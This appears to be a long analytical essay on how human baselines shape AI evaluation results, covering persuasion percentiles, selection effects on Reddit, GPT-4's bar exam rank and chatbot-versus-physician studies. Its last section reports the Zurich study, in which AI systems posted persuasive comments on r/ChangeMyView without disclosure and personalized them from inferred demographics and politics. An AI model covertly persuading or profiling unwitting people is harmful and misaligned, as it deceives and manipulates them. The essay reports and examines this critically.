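The five-point scale makes this worse because it caps the model's score. In the invented table, 5% of human replies have a 5, so if OpenAI counted only outright wins, a model that got a 5 for every reply would score 95%. If ties counted as half wins, the ceiling would be 97.5%, which leaves very little room between superhuman and perfect. If OpenAI had kept only persuasive human replies, a larger share would probably have earned a 5, and the ceiling would have been even lower.

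This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's statement that no model performed far better than humans. The models may have fallen well short of that level, or the test may have been nearly unable to detect such performance.

### Better than a bad reply

The score uses only the order of the ratings, so a 2 beats a 1 just as a 5 does. If every human reply got a 1 and every model reply a 2, the model would score 100% without writing anything persuasive. If all replies from both groups got a 5, and ties counted as half, the model would score 50% despite writing superbly.

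A higher percentile may therefore come from a better model or from worse human replies, and average ratings would help show which. In the invented table, the human replies average 2.55 and the model's average 3.9, so the model's replies are good by the rubric's standard as well as better than the forum's. Another set of ratings could give the same 82% with both averages below 3.

An evaluator who wants to know how persuasive the replies are in absolute terms has to measure their effect on readers. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. They compared the change with that in a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation. AI systems moved them by a further 8.2, or about 13 points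 in all. A campaign manager could use those figures, but not a percentile, to judge whether such conversations were worth paying for.

OpenAI could have published the share of human replies, and of each model's replies, that received each grade. Readers could then have counted the ties, seen what grade a typical reply received, and checked whether the model had beaten good arguments or only bad ones. But OpenAI couldn't have calculated a shift in opinion from its ratings.

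## Whose replies end up in the baseline?

A reply reaches a forum baseline only if someone who uses the site chose to write it, the moderators left it up, and the evaluator's sampling rule included it. Any of these steps can cause a selection effect, meaning that the sampled replies differ systematically from those of the group they stand for. Some steps lower the baseline, while others leave better replies than people in general would write, which raises the baseline and lowers the model's percentile.

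### Most people never reply

When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026, 25% said they ever used Reddit. The share was 40% among people under 30 and 6% among those aged 65 or over. It was 36% among college graduates and 12% among people with no more than a high school education. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reported a similar total a year earlier, up from 18% in 2021, and higher use among men and Democrats. Education probably helps with written argument, so a baseline drawn from Reddit users should be higher than one drawn from adults in general.

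Most Reddit users only read. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, notes a widely cited rule of thumb that about 90% of an online community's users never contribute. If the rule is roughly true of Reddit, only 2–3% of US adults write anything there.

Those who do write are very unequal. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted Reddit comments month by month through 2021. The most active fifth of commenters wrote 84% of the comments, while about half of all commenters wrote just one in a month. The researchers also fitted a formula for the number of comments C in a subreddit with U commenters:

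C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

A subreddit with 1,000 commenters would get about 3 comments per commenter in a month, and one with 100,000 would get about 8. Most of the extra comments come from a core of heavy users, who make up a smaller share of the commenters as the subreddit grows.

Heavy users write most forum replies, so a random sample of replies comes mostly from them. It's hard to guess whether this raises or lowers the baseline. Heavy users learn what works on a forum, but they may put little effort into each reply. An evaluator could avoid overrepresenting them by sampling writers first and then taking one reply from each.

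### Threads, moderators and timing

Much of the research on r/ChangeMyView uses a corpus that Tan, Niculae and colleagues described in *Winning Arguments* (2016), which holds 20,626 threads from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million comments. The forum then had about 211,000 subscribers. By March 2023 it had over 3 million users, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), so a baseline from the early threads comes from a much smaller and perhaps more devoted group. *Change My View?* adds that the forum attracts people who want good-faith debate and write fluent English, which should also raise the baseline.

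Moderators raise the baseline further by removing "low effort" replies, such as a link with no argument. People wrote those replies too, so leaving them out makes human performance look better than it was. Researchers then remove more. For *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska dropped about 5% of the comments in the corpus, including those with missing or deleted text and those of one or two words.

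Timing probably works in the other direction, at least for an evaluator who samples successful replies. Among posts that drew at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that each of the first two was three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early entry also helped among first-time participants, so the advantage does not seem to come only from veterans seeing new posts sooner. A weaker argument may therefore earn the delta because the poster read it first, while a stronger one that arrives late earns nothing.

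Whether a reply succeeds also depends on the thread. In about 70% of the active threads (those with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster), nobody won a delta. Some of those challengers must have argued well to a poster who was never going to change their mind. An evaluator who keeps only successful replies excludes all of those arguments, along with the posts that were hardest to answer.

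### What votes select

Reddit orders replies partly by votes, so a reply that gets ahead in votes early also gets more readers. Votes also favour a certain kind of reply, as van Nuenen found on r/relationship_advice.

The study began with 32,630 posts and 546,521 comments from October 2025 to January 2026. It kept a post only if someone other than the poster had written a top-level reply of at least 200 characters with a score of at least 5. That left about 35% of the posts. Van Nuenen compared four inexpensive models, from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with the top-voted replies. The models received only the text of each post.

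The comparison relied on counting words from fixed lists. For the "leave ratio", one list has terms such as "divorce" and "walk away", and another has terms such as "forgive" and "couples therapy". The ratio is the count from the first list divided by the total from both. It was 0.58 for the top-voted replies and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. The share of confident words ("definitely") among all confident and hedging words ("might") was 0.42 for the top-voted replies and at most 0.28 for any model. Word counts are crude, but two people who checked 50 pairs of human and model replies mostly saw the same differences.

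Votes on this subreddit reward certainty and directness, so the study's findings describe, in its words, "endorsed community advice, not representative human advice". Sampling the top-voted replies raises the baseline for a rater who wants decisive advice and lowers it for one who wants the adviser to ask what the poster has left out.

Selecting threads where commenters agree also changes the mix of topics. Controlling behaviour was the topic of 28% of the 153 threads where commenters most agreed on leaving, but only 8% of all posts. Van Nuenen suggests that the community is most certain when a story fits a familiar script, which is not necessarily when the situation is most serious.

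Part of the gap between the models and the forum came from the prompt. The human writers knew their audience, but the default prompt did not identify it for the models. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a commenter on the subreddit would, in a test on 500 posts, the difference in how often they favoured leaving shrank by 38%, and the difference in hedging shrank by 48%.

### One forum, three human standards

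The evaluator applies the last filter by choosing which of the surviving replies to use. Krishnappa and colleagues used all the top-level replies to each r/AskReddit question, while Van Nuenen used the highest-voted reply. An evaluator who samples delta winners uses arguments that changed at least one person's mind. Others filter by credentials, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with physician-tagged replies on r/AskDocs. OpenAI's description of its ChangeMyView test doesn't make clear whether it used all replies or a persuasive subset.

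Even "delta winner" has no fixed meaning. Dönmez and Falenska kept only posts on social and political topics, which left 864,890 comments. They reasoned that a poster may award a delta several messages after changing their mind, so they also counted all the winner's earlier comments in that exchange as delta comments. This gave 7,254 delta comments, or 0.8% of the total.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a much stricter rule, accepting only top-level replies that had earned a delta without any back-and-forth. They found 2,262 posts with at least one such reply, then paired each winning reply with a random unsuccessful top-level reply to the same post to make 3,016 pairs. This rule is fairer for judging a model that gets one attempt, because the human winner also needed only one. But it keeps only about 11% of the posts in the corpus, and probably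 those whose authors were easiest to persuade.

How much harder delta winners are to beat than ordinary replies depends on how closely deltas track raters' judgments. Suppose a model scores 82% against all replies, with the bell curves and equal spreads assumed earlier, and the evaluator keeps only the tenth of human replies that won a delta.

| How awards relate to raters' scores | Model's score against the winners |
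|---|---|
| No relation | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 62% |
| Awards go to exactly the top-rated tenth | 34% |

The real relation may be weak. Chen and colleagues showed each reply in their pairs to eight language models and asked whether it would change the poster's view. The models were right 54 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters may do better, but the strongest sign of a winning reply in that study was its length. In an earlier set of pairs, matched for similar wording, Tan and colleagues picked the winner about 60% of the time from word counts alone.

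Delta winners can also lose badly to a model. When Dönmez and Falenska asked crowd workers to choose between a delta comment and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo, the majority picked the model's reply for 83 of 100 posts. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-3.5 had scored about 50 at best. The model would probably have done worse against delta winners if they were reliably tougher opponents, unless OpenAI had used delta winners too. The two tests also used different raters and questions, so neither result refutes the other. Some of the delta comments may also have come from the middle of a conversation that the crowd workers never saw, which would have made the comments look weaker than they were.

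### The bar exam precedent

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that qualifies lawyers in the United States, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documentation for the percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a figure approaching the 90th percentile in a footnote, citing a chart "from a recent exam administration".

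The figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. On the same scale, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
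|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July test takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are estimates, because the examiners don't publish score distributions for those groups. Martínez assumed a bell curve with the official average for first-time takers, 287.6, and worked out its spread from pass rates in New York. To represent people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark. (The paper's abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for the whole exam, which is the value its conversion table shows for a score of 300.)

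The essay figure fell furthest because GPT-4's score of 140 was only just above the cut-off of 135 that Martínez used. Martínez also questioned the score itself, since the graders had neither the official rubric nor training in marking bar exams.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, as VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, the February group is hard to defend as representative of test takers in general, let alone lawyers. The 62nd percentile seems the best single measure of how GPT-4 compares with people taking the exam, because it counts each person once.

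Martínez could make this correction because the examiners publish average scores and pass rates, which have no counterpart for OpenAI's ChangeMyView test.

### Comparing models with a biased group

When an exam is used to see whether each new model beats the last, it hardly matters which people are in the human baseline. If one model scores higher than another, changing the comparison group can't reverse their order.

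The size of the gap still depends on the group. In Martínez's conversion table, improving from 300 to 330 points raises a score by 9 percentile points among February test takers and by 35 among people who passed. Differences can also disappear at the top or bottom of the scale. Every score of 340 or more converts to "99+" among February test takers, and every score below 270 converts to zero among people who passed. The group therefore has to include people who score well above and well below every model in the comparison.

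The score from a forum baseline is an average over many replies of varying quality, so the choice of human replies can change which model looks better. Suppose raters give every reply by model A a 3, while half of model B's replies get a 1 and the other half get a 5. If the human replies in the sample all got a 2, A would score 100% and B 50%. If the human replies all got a 4, A would score zero and B would still score 50%.

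Changing the human replies in the baseline can't reverse the order of two models if one model has at least as large a share of replies as the other at or above every grade. An evaluator can check this from the ratings of the models' replies alone.

The human replies, posts and raters must also stay the same from one model to the next. Otherwise a change in the baseline looks like progress or decline in the models. GPT-4's bar exam percentile halved between the first and last rows of the table, even though the model hadn't changed.

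A stable ranking of models also doesn't justify a fixed threshold such as OpenAI's 95th percentile, because the score needed to reach it depends on the comparison group. On the bar exam, a score a little above 310 would exceed the 95th percentile among February test takers, but it would take more than 350 to do so among people who passed.

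## What happens when a volunteer's short reply stands for a professional's best work?

A doctor who answers a question on r/AskDocs does it for free, perhaps on a phone between appointments. A model in an evaluation writes several paragraphs in seconds, whatever the question. If raters prefer the model's answer, the model may be better at medicine, or the doctor may have put little effort into the reply.

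The effort gap is any difference between the human and the model in time, incentive, instructions, length, tools or number of attempts. OpenAI prompted its models to persuade the original poster, whereas nobody tells a forum writer what raters will later reward. Instructions alone can matter a good deal. Van Nuenen's models moved closer to r/relationship_advice replies once the prompt asked them to write as commenters. The number of attempts also matters, because a system can write many drafts and post only one. The University of Zurich team's system chose from sixteen.

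Recruited writers can also be given too little instruction. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) compared a model's answers with physicians' and notes that the physicians saw no examples of the kind of answer raters preferred.

Since forum replies come with no record of the writer's time or tools, evaluators usually use length as a stand-in for effort.

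### ChatGPT and the doctors of r/AskDocs

The best-known medical comparison of this kind is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a forum partly because ChatGPT did not comply with US health privacy law, so they could not give it real patients' messages. They randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a user's question and the first reply from a verified physician. They chose physicians' replies because they expected these to be better than replies from other health workers or laypeople.

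In December 2022, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, which ran GPT-3.5. They removed giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Three licensed health professionals from a team of five then read each question with both answers in random order, picked the better answer, and rated each one from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy.

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians' averaged 3.26 and 2.15. The average quality rating was below "acceptable" for 27.2% of the physicians' replies and 2.6% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians', and a quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer.

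One user had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the user would be fine, that people should flush the eye after any chemical splash, and that Poison Control could help. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, described the symptoms that would need medical attention, and ended by saying blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply.

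They also all preferred ChatGPT's answer to a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar, although they gave the physician's list of warning signs a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33). ChatGPT scored much higher for empathy, so they seem to have considered more than the medical advice when choosing the better answer.

If Ayers and colleagues had reported their result as a percentile, as OpenAI did, ChatGPT would have ranked at about the 79th percentile of physicians. But the raters compared its answers with physicians' replies to strangers, which were typically a few sentences long.

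### How much goes with length

When Ayers and colleagues counted only physician replies longer than the median, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%. For the longest quarter of replies, it fell to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). It follows that ChatGPT won about 86% of comparisons with the shorter half of the replies and about 81% with the next quarter, so most of the drop comes from the longest replies.

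Part of the gap between ChatGPT and the physicians is associated with reply length. Comparing the same ChatGPT replies with only the longest quarter of physician replies would have moved ChatGPT from the 79th percentile of physicians to the 62nd.

ChatGPT still won against the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, but those started at about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average, so the analysis can't show what would have happened at equal length. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computer scientist James Davenport argued that it was unclear whether ChatGPT would win if the lengths were the same. That seems fair, though the analysis doesn't show that ChatGPT would lose either.

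Length is also a poor measure of effort. A specialist who knows the answer at once may need only a dozen words, while another doctor may ramble. Doctors may also write more when a question needs a longer answer. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated physicians' answers to medium and hard questions as more complete and more empathetic than their answers to easy ones. So the long replies on r/AskDocs may have taken more work than the short ones, but they may also have answered different kinds of questions.

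A more direct test is to tell the chatbot to write less. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) gave three chatbots 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and asked them to stay within 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, averaging 136 and 140 words, but Claude averaged 198. Cancer and palliative care specialists still rated all three chatbots above the physicians for quality and empathy. GPT-4 scored 3.52 for quality, compared with 3.00 for the physicians.

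This is good evidence that length doesn't explain everything, though the match is imperfect because the chatbots wrote about the same amount each time while the physicians' replies varied widely around their average length. The ratings for the physicians' replies also varied more, and Chen, Parsa and colleagues suspect that doctors put less effort and commitment into an anonymous forum than into caring for a real patient.

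Longer replies may improve satisfaction mainly when the replies are very short to begin with. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies averaged 1,471. Satisfaction rose with length for the clinicians' replies but not for the AI replies.

### Objections to the r/AskDocs study

Ayers and colleagues listed several limitations. The raters were coauthors, nobody had validated the rating scales, and the raters might have mistaken length for empathy. They considered accuracy only as part of quality and did not check separately for errors or invented facts. No patients rated the answers. Forum questions may also differ from those that patients send to their own doctors, who can draw on medical records and an existing relationship.

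Davenport added that the length and style of the answers must have made it obvious which were ChatGPT's. He also thought that in one case the raters had rewarded a less accurate answer. The physician told a user who had swallowed a toothpick that it had probably passed into the intestines. ChatGPT wrote that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer.

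*Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal by Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), suggests that the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user. The physicians wrote in the style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its normal chat style. The instruction would have made the two more alike, but it would also have made the chatbot copy a forum habit that patients may not like.

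Nello Cristianini, another scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought the comparison was fair because the doctors and ChatGPT worked from the same text, with no other information about the patient. He was right that they had the same information, but the effort behind their answers still differed. Anthony Cohn, also quoted there, expected ChatGPT's answers to be longer because physicians typically have to respond quickly.

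### Doctors answering at work

Real clinic messages remove one part of the gap, because the doctor is responsible for the patient. They don't remove time pressure.

Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, had GPT-3.5 answer messages that patients had sent through a hospital's website. They told it to be compassionate, accurate and concise, preferably using fewer than 150 characters. Forty-nine primary care clinicians rated ten of its replies and ten real replies from doctors, without knowing which were which. GPT-3.5 scored higher on empathy (3.57 against 3.07) and slightly higher on readability, but relevance and medical accuracy did not differ statistically significantly. Twenty replies is a small sample, and the doctors and GPT-3.5 answered different messages, so one side may have had easier questions.

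*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study and had patients as well as doctors judge the replies. It collected 4,257 records of text consultations from 17 cancer doctors in China and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. When patients wanted an explanation of a symptom or test result, a panel of 20 cancer patients found the doctors' and GPT-4's replies about equally trustworthy. For messages about treatment decisions, the panel rated 93.3% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. The patients thought the doctors were more empathetic, while three cancer doctors who reviewed the replies thought GPT-4 was.

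The study gave GPT-4 only the patient's side of each conversation, which put it at a disadvantage because later messages could refer to advice from the doctor that it didn't have. Only 17 of the 60 invited doctors took part, and they supplied their own records, so their replies may have been better than average. Even so, the disagreement about empathy is a problem for the r/AskDocs result, which relied entirely on professional raters.

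The strongest contrast comes from the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany, where doctors and pharmacists research and draft replies to colleagues' questions about medicines, and a senior physician must approve each one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 of these replies with GPT-3.5's, using the same quality scale as the r/AskDocs study. Three evaluators preferred the centre's reply in 97 to 100% of cases. The centre's replies had a median of only 77 words, against 186 for GPT-3.5.

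Krichevsky and colleagues estimate from experience that each human reply took about 30 to 120 minutes, although nobody timed them. If that is roughly right, a reply not much longer than the average one on r/AskDocs can take an hour's work, and its word count would show very little of that effort.

Four of these studies included GPT-3.5. The scores below measure quality, except in Kaur and colleagues' study, where they measure medical accuracy.

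| Study | Source of the human replies | Length requested from GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | r/AskDocs, general questions | No limit | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Chen, Parsa and colleagues | r/AskDocs, cancer questions | 125 words | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Clinic messages | Preferably under 150 characters | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Drug information centre | No limit | 2 (median) | 5 (median) |

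The model's lead shrinks down the table and then becomes a large deficit, but other things change besides effort. The Hannover questions were harder, in German, and came from clinicians. The evaluators there had co-written the study and correctly identified almost every AI answer, which may have biased them against the AI. The table therefore can't show how many points the difference in effort accounts for, but it does show that GPT-3.5's 79% on r/AskDocs didn't measure how it ranks among physicians in general.

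### Doctors writing for the test

Evaluators can narrow the effort gap by recruiting doctors to write answers for the evaluation. OpenAI did this for HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. Its grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other.

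Some of the doctors wrote their answers alone, and others edited a model's answers. Those who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, and those who wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without any human editing. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so the test may suit models better than doctors. A doctor used to leaving out what a patient doesn't need would probably lose marks for completeness.

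Doctors who edit a draft may not give full effort either. In *Editing with AI* (2025), most doctors made minimal changes to a model's answers. They often left advice that differed from their own practice if it was "not completely wrong". They also cut the average answer from 356 characters to 264, which might help a patient but could lower the score on a test that rewards completeness.

OpenAI gave its physicians better conditions in a later test, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had specialists in the relevant field answer every case with web access and no time limit. The scoring procedure adjusts for the length of the answer, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results from April 2026:

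| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

This result is harder to dismiss than the r/AskDocs one. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included extra difficult conversations, which should have lowered the models' scores. But OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it. The doctors were also offered unlimited time, but some may have stopped once an answer seemed good enough.

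The results also show that the conditions a model works under matter as much as a person's. GPT-5.4 gained 10.9 points inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which includes a search tool for medical literature. Without it, the model led the physicians by only 4.4 points.

Recruiting people doesn't guarantee that they will do their best work. For *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) recruited six senior diabetes specialists and set no time limit, but asked them to write as they would to a patient in routine practice and suggested 150 to 250 words. A system built on GPT-5.1 averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists averaged 3.58, a difference that the length of the answers did not explain.

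However, while building the system, the researchers had a clinician comment on sample answers and used the comments to improve the prompt, which asked for empathy. The specialists received no such feedback on their answers. The study was also small and used invented patient histories, and the same six specialists rated the answers, although none rated their own.

Evaluators sometimes take away tools that doctors would normally use. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), 21 physicians worked on published cases without search engines or other outside resources. The ban kept them from looking up the solutions, but it could also have lowered their scores below what they would achieve at work. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (2026), cardiologists could consult guidelines and research but not generative AI. That rule keeps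 the human baseline separate from the model, but it is becoming less realistic. The Decoder cites a 2026 survey in which 72% of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice.

### Typical effort or best effort

Ordinary forum replies are the right baseline for finding out what people now receive. Someone who posts on r/AskDocs gets the 52-word reply, even if the doctor could have written a better one with an hour to spare. The same is true in clinics. Ayers and colleagues cite research in which each electronic message from a patient added 2.3 minutes of work. At that pace, few patients get replies as carefully researched as the Hannover ones, so a baseline built from such replies would not reflect the service most patients have. A model's ability to write a full, patient answer to every question is then an advantage over the people it would replace.

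A model's answers can get high ratings and still not be ready to send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that raters often judged AI replies as good as clinicians' or better. But when hospitals tried AI drafts in practice, clinicians seldom used them and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

Ordinary forum replies are the wrong baseline for a claim about what people can do. A doctor who quickly writes one line about bleach may know everything in ChatGPT's longer answer. To conclude that the model can give more informative answers than doctors can, an evaluator would need to compare it with doctors who had time, their usual tools, clear instructions and a reason to try.

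The same problem affects persuasion tests. A person who replies on r/ChangeMyView to pass the time may write less persuasively than someone whose job depends on the result. If a developer wants to know whether a model adds to what a well-funded campaign can already do, a baseline of casual replies is too low. A low baseline gives an earlier warning, but people may also learn to ignore such warnings, since a model that beats casual writers hasn't been shown to beat determined ones.

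A test of best effort should also elicit the model's best performance. ChatGPT answered each r/AskDocs question once, without a special prompt or a choice of drafts, so its 79% reflects something close to its typical performance. Evaluators can also narrow the effort gap by restricting the AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they limited one to human speed and length. To measure the gap, evaluators could have the same doctors answer some questions in two minutes and others in an hour, assign the questions at random, and have the same raters judge both sets of answers.

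## What happens when the original posters are the judges?

A rater who calls an argument persuasive is guessing how it would affect someone else, or perhaps grading how well it is written. Only the original poster can report whether the argument changed the view under debate. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich applied that standard to AI models by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, without telling anyone there, and counting how many won a delta.

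### What a delta records

To award a delta, the poster replies to a comment with the symbol and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot then confirms the award and adds it to a public leaderboard, as Tan and colleagues describe. Because writing the explanation takes some effort and means admitting a mistake in public, a delta is probably better evidence of a changed mind than a rater's 5. It also identifies the comment responsible.

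A delta is a noisy, yes-or-no measure. Some posters may award one out of politeness or to look open-minded, and others may change their minds but never return to award one. A delta also can't show whether the change lasted. Users other than the original poster can award deltas too, so researchers have to decide whose to count, and Tan and colleagues counted only the original poster's.

The missing deltas are harder to interpret than the awarded ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a reply without a direct delta may have persuaded the poster after some back-and-forth.

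The posters are also unusual because they have asked people to argue with them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

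The Zurich team hid that an AI was writing, but posters knew the replies were meant to persuade them, since every top-level reply on r/ChangeMyView has to challenge the poster. This makes the forum more like Kalla's open conversation. A high delta rate there doesn't mean that the same comments would persuade people who hadn't asked for a debate.

### Three kinds of AI comment

The team's draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the system worked. It randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions:

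- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalized:** the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

The first two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the system produced 16 drafts, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning draft was posted after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

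The team commented on 1,061 posts, then dropped those that were no longer online, which left 478. The last two columns of the table compare each condition's delta rate with the rates of individual forum users.

| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users counted | Percentile among "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
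| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Fine-tuned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human top-level replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

Personalization, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. If the three groups were of equal size, the gap between the personalized and generic conditions is about two deltas. The fine-tuned model did worst, although it was trained on comments that had persuaded people. Perhaps it learned to write like a good forum user, and the other models were already more persuasive than a good forum user. But it also relied on GPT-4o alone, and its confidence interval overlaps slightly with that of the generic condition, so the reason is unclear.

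### A percentile of people

The Zurich percentiles rank users, whereas OpenAI's percentile ranks replies. The Zurich team calculated the share of each user's comments that had won a delta in the year before the experiment, then found where each AI condition's rate would fall among those shares. They included only users with at least 30 comments in that year, and "experts" also needed at least 30 deltas from before the year began. The personalized AI's 99.4 therefore means its delta rate was higher than those of 99.4% of fairly active commenters.

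Each person counts once, however much they write. But "all users" leaves out people who comment only occasionally, who make up most commenters.

The remaining users' rates are partly luck. Suppose someone writes 30 comments in a year and each has a 2.7% chance of winning a delta. That person has a 44% chance of winning none and about a 5% chance of winning three or more. Three out of 30 is 10%, enough to outrank the fine-tuned model. In the real data, about 11% of users outranked it, and some of them may have been ordinary commenters who got lucky. This noise puts more users at the top of the distribution, so it probably makes the AI's percentiles slightly too low.

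The definition of an expert is based on the number of deltas, not the success rate. Someone with 30 deltas from 2,000 comments would qualify with a rate of 1.5%, below the forum's average. The group therefore includes some people who comment a lot rather than persuade well. Even so, about a quarter of the experts outranked the fine-tuned model, compared with a ninth of all users, so the label picks out better persuaders. The researchers report that the results held when they changed both thresholds.

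They also wrote that the personalized AI's rank was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That claim goes too far, because a high rank among hobbyists on a forum for people who want to hear the other side is weak evidence of existential risk.

### Was it a fair contest?

The team randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions but did not randomize between AI and human replies, so differences between the AI conditions are easier to trust than the gap between AI and people. The human rate of 2.7% covers everyone who left a top-level reply, regardless of effort, and few of them would have written 16 drafts and posted the best.

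How the team averaged the human replies may matter even more. The AI normally left one comment per post, so each post had about the same weight in its delta rate. The human rate pools all the replies, so posts with many replies dominate it. Any one reply is least likely to earn a delta on those posts, because deltas don't increase in proportion to replies. Tan and colleagues found that posters who awarded any deltas gave 1.5 on average, and that the chance of changing a poster's mind levelled off as more people joined in.

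Suppose one post gets 5 human replies, another gets 45, and each poster awards one delta. Pooling the replies gives a human rate of 2 in 50, or 4%. But a person who wrote one typical reply to each post would have a 20% chance of a delta on the first and about 2% on the second, an average of 11%. Pooling therefore makes the human rate look too low, by an amount that depends on how unevenly replies are spread across posts on r/ChangeMyView. Comparing each AI comment with one randomly chosen human reply to the same post would solve the problem.

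The team credited a top-level reply with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion beneath it. This favoured the human side, because a person could get credit for an argument that someone else made further down.

The choice of posts could also have affected the result. The system skipped posts that needed knowledge from after December 2023, and the draft doesn't mention applying the same filter to the human replies. Posts about recent news might be easier or harder to argue with, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

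Deleted posts are a bigger concern, because they made up 55% of the total and posters could delete them after reading the AI's comment. If people who were annoyed or unconvinced deleted their posts more often, the remaining 478 came from unusually persuadable posters. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on those remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

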